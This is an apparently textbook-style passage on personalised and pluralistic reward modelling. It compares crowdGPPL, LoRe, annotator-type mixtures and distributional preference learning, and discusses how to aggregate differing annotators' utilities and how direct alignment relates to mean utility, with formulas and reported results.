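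Partial pooling can also make predictions worse, as PEBS did for 28.1% of participants. With about three ratings per person, it did worse overall than the shared line, and it did better only with five or more. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the group's, so if an under-represented community contributes less data, the method will correct least for its members' habits. Grouping people by demographics would not solve this. Of six characteristics that Raj examined, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a detectable relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

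## What can be fitted instead of one shared utility?

An offset or a multiplier can't describe someone who agrees with the other annotators about accuracy but disagrees with them about length. That takes more than one utility function. A developer could fit each annotator entirely separately, but few annotators give enough labels for that, and it ignores whatever they have in common. The main alternatives share information between annotators. In order of how much they let annotators differ, they are:

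| What the developer fits | What varies between annotators | What the data must record |
|---|---|---|
| A consensus plus personal deviations | The whole utility function | Who gave each label |
| A few utility functions with personal weights | The weights | Who gave each label |
| A few types of annotator | The type someone belongs to | Who gave each label |
| A distribution of utilities for each item | Nothing that the model can trace to a person | Only the comparisons |

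According to Xu and Jurgens, giving each annotator a separate output layer in a neural network doesn't scale to thousands of annotators with few labels each. Later models therefore describe each annotator with a short list of numbers and learn everything else from the whole group.

### A consensus plus personal deviations

In crowdGPPL, a model by Simpson and Gurevych, annotator $k$'s utility for item $a$ is

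$$u^{(k)}_a = t_a + \sum_{c=1}^{C} w^{(k)}_c\, v_c(a)$$

Here $t$ is the consensus utility. Each $v_c$ is a pattern of taste that some annotators share, such as a particular ranking of science fiction novels, and $w^{(k)}_c$ is how strongly annotator $k$ shares it. The probability that annotator $k$ chooses $a$ over $b$ is $\Phi(u^{(k)}_a - u^{(k)}_b)$, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all labels. Gaussian-process priors on $t$ and the $v_c$ let the model predict utilities for new items from their features.

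The likelihood alone can't separate the consensus $t$ from the deviations, because adding 1 to every annotator's weight on $v_c$ and subtracting $v_c$ from $t$ leaves every utility unchanged. The prior separates them by centring the weights on zero, so the deviations roughly cancel out across annotators and the consensus ends up close to their average utility.

This limits how much a prolific annotator can move the result. In an earlier example, three annotators had utility gaps of 2.20, 1.39 and −2.20, and the pooled gap fell from 0.41 to −0.78 when annotator 3 gave 50 labels instead of 10. A simplified version of crowdGPPL for a single pair might have annotators' gaps vary around the consensus with a standard deviation of 2. An annotator whose own estimate has sampling variance $V$ then gets a weight proportional to $1/(4+V)$. More labels shrink $V$, but $1/(4+V)$ can't exceed 1/4. When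 annotator 3 goes from 10 labels to 50, it rises only from 0.20 to 0.24, and the consensus gap falls from 0.49 to 0.32.

Simpson and Gurevych tested crowdGPPL on people's rankings of types of sushi, which they converted into comparisons. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a person's held-out choices.

| | 100 people, 5 comparisons each | 100 people, 20 each | 5,000 people, 10 each |
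|---|---|---|---|
| One shared utility | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A separate utility for each person | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| crowdGPPL | 71% | 84% | 76% |

More labels didn't improve the shared utility, because its errors came from disagreement between people rather than noise. Sharing information between people helped most when each had given only five labels. With twenty labels each, fitting each person separately worked nearly as well, but they were choosing among only ten kinds of sushi, which is much easier than fitting someone's taste in chatbot responses.

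The gains were smaller on the data about convincing arguments described earlier, where 1,442 annotators gave about 11 training labels each. Accuracy at predicting the consensus rose from 77% with one shared utility to 79%, and accuracy at predicting individual annotators' choices rose from 71% to 72%. A method based on Crowd-BT, which treats disagreement as unreliability, scored 75% and 69%, so on this subjective task modelling annotators' reliability did worse than ignoring their identities. Without the consensus, accuracy on individuals' choices fell to 68%, probably because many annotators had given too few labels to reveal much about their own tastes.

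### A few utility functions with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, drop the separate consensus and describe everyone as a mixture of $B$ shared utility functions. Their method maximises

$$\sum_{k} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{s} \log \sigma\Big( \sum_{c=1}^{B} w^{(k)}_c \big[ v_c(\text{chosen}_s) - v_c(\text{rejected}_s) \big] \Big)$$

where $s$ runs over annotator $k$'s $n_k$ labels. Each annotator's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Dividing by $n_k$ gives every annotator equal influence, as in the reweighted sum discussed earlier. In the experiments, the shared functions $v_c$ are a small trainable layer on top of an existing reward model. Once the developer has fitted them, a new annotator needs only $B$ weights.

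An earlier example had two annotators who cared only about accuracy and a third who cared only about brevity. With one shared utility, the third annotator's multiplier was zero. With two functions, one for accuracy and one for brevity, the first two annotators have weights of (1, 0) and the third has (0, 1). The third annotator's labels now determine the brevity function and don't affect the accuracy function.

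| Data | Training labels per annotator | One shared utility | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, nearly distinct types | 45 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Simulated, more similar tastes | 45 | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

These figures average accuracy over annotators in the training data and new ones. The new annotators gave 9 labels each in the simulations, 50 for the summaries and about 4 in PRISM. The simulated annotators were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is what LoRe assumes, so the results on real people are more informative. On the summaries, LoRe's advantage halved when annotators gave 150 labels instead of 100.

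LoRe did surprisingly well on PRISM. Four comparisons give very little information about a person's weights, yet LoRe had its largest advantage there and did as well on new annotators as on those it was trained on. Some of the gain may have come from a better shared component rather than from personalisation. A developer could check this by giving everyone the same weights and measuring how far accuracy falls.

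Personalisation can also do worse than a shared utility. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with variational preference learning, which uses a network to summarise a person's comparisons as a code, and with PAL, which represents a person's ideal response as a mixture of prototypes. On new PRISM annotators, the latter two scored 58.2% and 59.0%, below the shared utility's 61.0%. With so few labels, it makes sense to track the uncertainty in a person's weights, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does.

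Requiring non-negative weights stops the model from reversing an annotator's votes, but the model then needs two separate functions to represent people with opposite tastes. Because the weights must also add up to 1, the model can predict a careless annotator's near-random choices only by mixing functions that cancel out.

If the weights can take any value, the shared functions have no fixed meaning. A developer could replace "accuracy" and "brevity" with their sum and difference, adjust everyone's weights, and get the same predictions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe by separating what annotators have in common from how they differ, so that researchers can study each separately.

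### A few types of annotator

A stricter model assumes that there are $M$ types of annotator and that everyone belongs to one of them. If type $m$ has utilities $u^{(m)}$ and makes up a share $\pi_m$ of the population, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_k \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m \prod_{s} \sigma\big(u^{(m)}_{\text{chosen}_s} - u^{(m)}_{\text{rejected}_s}\big)$$

where $s$ again runs over annotator $k$'s labels. The usual algorithm, expectation–maximisation, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

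1. For each annotator, use all their labels to calculate the probability that they belong to each type.
2. Refit each type's utilities to everyone's labels, weighting each annotator by the probability from step 1, and set each $\pi_m$ to the average of those probabilities.

Suppose one type of annotator picks the longer response 88% of the time, the other type picks it 12% of the time, and the two types are equally common. An annotator who picks the longer response in a single comparison has an 88% chance of belonging to the first type. One who picks it in three out of four comparisons has a 98% chance. So a few labels are enough to classify annotators if the types are very different and the developer already knows how each type chooses.

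Learning what the types are like is harder. The product over $s$ keeps each person's labels together, so the fit can detect that people who like short poems also like short code. With one label per person, the likelihood depends only on pooled win rates, which are often consistent with many different sets of types. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version that trains language models directly instead of fitting utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* criticizes this version as complicated and lacking guarantees. In the simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues described earlier, with one choice per user, this version recovered the three personalities poorly.

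Types also waste information when people's tastes partly overlap. Simpson and Gurevych give the example of two users who both like one genre of music but have different preferences over other genres. A model with types has to put them in the same type or in different types, while a model with personal weights can use what they share.

A mixture can be more useful as a starting point for each new user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring chatbot that answers each question in two of six teaching styles and lets the student choose. The method fits a mixture to earlier students' choices, then updates its estimate for the current student after each of 24 questions. Compared with showing random pairs of styles, it reduced the gap in quality between the displayed answers and the student's best option by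 44% to 48%. This is a little over half the reduction possible with a linear utility chosen for each student in hindsight. A language model simulated the students, though its choices matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the two matched each other.

### A distribution of utilities for each item

If nobody recorded who gave each label, none of these methods will work. For this case, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each item a range of utilities. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. To model a comparison, it draws a utility for each response, and the higher one wins:

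$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

If every response had the same $s$, the model would be Thurstone's Case V. A divisive response gets a larger $s$, which moves its predicted win rates towards one half. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

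Because the comparisons are anonymous, $s$ includes noise as well as disagreement. The model also draws the two utilities independently, although the same person judges both responses. Suppose annotators' utilities for a response have a standard deviation of 5, and correcting its spelling adds 0.1 for everyone. If they always choose the response they value more, all of them will choose the corrected version, but the formula predicts that only 51% will, even with the true means and standard deviations.

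#### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion applied to each label, so the data resembles comparisons from two groups of annotators who want different things.

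In the original data, the prompt usually revealed the criterion, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

They trained the reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

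| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

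The model trained only on harmlessness was nearly always safe but no better than chance at recognising helpful responses. Training on the pooled labels produced a compromise model that preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs, partly because a harmful answer to a jailbreak is often more helpful than a refusal.

The risk-averse versions rank responses by the first percentile of their utilities instead of the mean. In the simpler version, the first percentile is $\mu - 2.33s$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher because its first percentile is about −1.2, compared with −2.5 for the harmful answer.

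Without risk aversion, the new models were no safer than the ordinary pooled model, and both did slightly worse. With risk aversion, the categorical model preferred the harmful response in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the pooled model, and lost only two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The simpler version reduced the number only to 38, a drop that may be due to chance in a test of this size.

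The method can also help detect that a dataset mixes several criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of all variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means, which they call explained variance:

| Training labels | Mean and standard deviation | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

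Explained variance fell in both versions when the researchers combined the labels. But it was 0.53 for mixed labels in one version and 0.53 for pure harmlessness labels in the other, so no fixed threshold shows that annotators disagree. A developer would need to compare against a similar dataset labeled by a single criterion, and may not have one.

#### When risk aversion protects the wrong people

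Avoiding divisive responses makes sense when the danger is a harmful answer, but it can do damage when the danger is leaving out something useful. In the college chatbot example, suppose information about grants has a utility of −1 for 80% of students and 5 for the other 20%, and leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. Including it has the higher mean, 0.2, but its first percentile is −1, so a risk-averse system would leave it out. The simpler version would penalize including it even more, because a large benefit to a few students raises the standard deviation just as a large harm would.

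### Separate utilities leave the developer to combine people

A pooled fit combines people automatically, by something close to the Borda rule. With separate utilities, the developer has to choose a rule. In the earlier example about summaries, three equally common types of annotator gave short, medium and long summaries utilities of (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Three reasonable rules lead to different choices:

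| Rule | Summary chosen | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean | Short or long | 1.33 | 0 |
| Maximise the utility of the worst-off type | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Personalise | Each type's favourite | 3 | 1 |

Personalising is the best option here, and it doesn't require weighing one person's utility against another's. But the developer has to know something about each user's preferences. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its method with LoRe and similar ones, which learn from the user's own labelled comparisons, on only one of its three families of benchmarks. In the other two, every prompt came from a different user, who had a history but no preference labels. Someone who has given no labels gets a default based on other people, so a low-income student's first question about college could still get the answer that suits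 the majority.

Sometimes a single answer also has to serve everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives truth and safety as cases where a common standard may matter more than individual taste.

#### Comparing utilities between people

The worst-off rule's choice can change when we shift all of one type's utilities by the same amount, a problem the table doesn't show. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a person's utilities, so we can subtract 10 from all the utilities of the type that likes long summaries without changing any of its predicted choices. That type is then the worst off whatever the developer does, so the rule picks long summaries. If we instead subtract 10 from the utilities of the type that likes short summaries, the rule picks short ones.

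*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that this is a general problem. The proof covers any rule that calculates a response's combined utility from the separate types' utilities for that response. Under weak conditions, such a rule's ranking is independent of these arbitrary constants only if the rule is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. This excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. A developer can still use these rules by choosing a zero point, for example by measuring everyone's gain over the current model's response. The comparisons don't provide this zero point, so the developer has to justify it in some other way.

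A weighted sum avoids the zero-point problem but still depends on each person's unit. The paper assumes that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same amount of noise, so each person's unit depends on how consistently they choose, and a very consistent person may not care much. LoRe uses a different convention, requiring weights to add up to 1, but this doesn't show that two people's units are equal either.

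Rescaling each annotator's utilities to run from 0 to 1 can change which response has the higher mean, even though it looks fair. If 80% of annotators prefer response B to response A by 1 and 20% prefer A by 5, the mean favours A by 0.2. After rescaling, every gap is 1 and the mean favours B by 0.6. With only two responses, rescaling amounts to a majority vote. With more, adding a response that one annotator rates far below the others shrinks that annotator's gaps between the others, so the combined ranking again depends on which other responses are included.

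Voting on rankings avoids the problem of comparing units of utility between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits each person's weights on a few shared utility functions and uses the resulting utilities as a jury. A language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's fitted utility ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying all of someone's weights by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, so it can't change the outcome.

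However, the voting rule can change the result. Freedman simulated jurors with moral views attributed to the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and drew juries of 30 to answer three questions. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When juries mixed centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, for example, plurality and instant-runoff voting usually chose one response, while the Borda and Copeland rules usually chose another. Freedman invented the jurors' weights and supplied the shared functions, so the test mainly illustrates that the voting rule matters more when jurors disagree. Rankings also discard the strength of preferences, so with the 80% and 20% above, all four rules would choose B.

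### What direct training can recover

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* examines how close a developer can get to maximising mean utility by training the language model directly on comparisons, and how this depends on what information about annotators the data include.

Anonymous comparisons don't determine mean utility or the variance $V$ of people's utility gaps, and correcting the pooled win rate would require knowing $V$.

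Two labels from each person are enough to estimate $V$ approximately. The developer trains a second model on pairs of labels from the same person to predict how likely a random person is to give both answers. Let $J_1$ be its prediction that someone would choose $a$ over $b$ on two independent occasions, and $J_2$ its prediction that they would choose $a$ and then $b$. The sum $J_1 + J_2$ is the average probability of choosing $a$, so $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of that probability between people. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts this to a variance in utility gaps:

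$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar z)^2}$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean gap. The data don't need to contain repeated questions, because the second model can generalise from a person's answers to different ones.

The conversion is accurate only for small gaps. In the 80/20 example, it gives a variance of 1.4 when the true value is 5.8. This underestimate may help explain why a correction stronger than the theory recommends worked better in the paper's small simulation with three types of user. Ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest mean utility. Increasing the correction made those responses more likely.

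If the developer can get a label from every type of user on every pair, exact recovery is possible in principle. The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose there are $M$ equally common types, and type $m$ prefers $a$ to $b$ by $z_m$. The odds that they all choose $a$ rather than all choosing $b$ are

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\sigma(z_m)}{\sigma(-z_m)} = e^{z_1 + \dots + z_M}$$

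The log-odds among unanimous labels are therefore $M$ times the mean gap, and the training loss divides out the $M$.

Keeping only the unanimous cases wastes most of the data. If we treat the 80/20 example as five types, four of which prefer B by 1 and one of which prefers A by 5, all five agree only 0.7% of the time. A wins 73% of those cases, which correctly gives a mean gap of 0.2 in its favour, but the developer has to buy about 700 labels for each unanimous case. The paper proves that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers mean utility has to discard every case of disagreement.

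In the paper's test with simulated preferences about length, training on unanimous labels raised a directly trained language model's agreement with mean utility from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers got these labels by sampling the simulated users' answers until they all agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

The paper's practical suggestion is to fit a utility for each type of annotator, average them, relabel the comparisons with the average, and then train the language model directly on the new labels. This uses all the original labels, provided that the developer can learn the separate utilities, which normally means training and storing several reward models. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a few shared functions, averaging takes much less compute and storage, because the mean utility is the same set of functions with everyone's weights averaged. The developer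 ends up with one utility function again, but it depends on how strongly people seem to feel, judging from their choices, as well as on how often each response wins.
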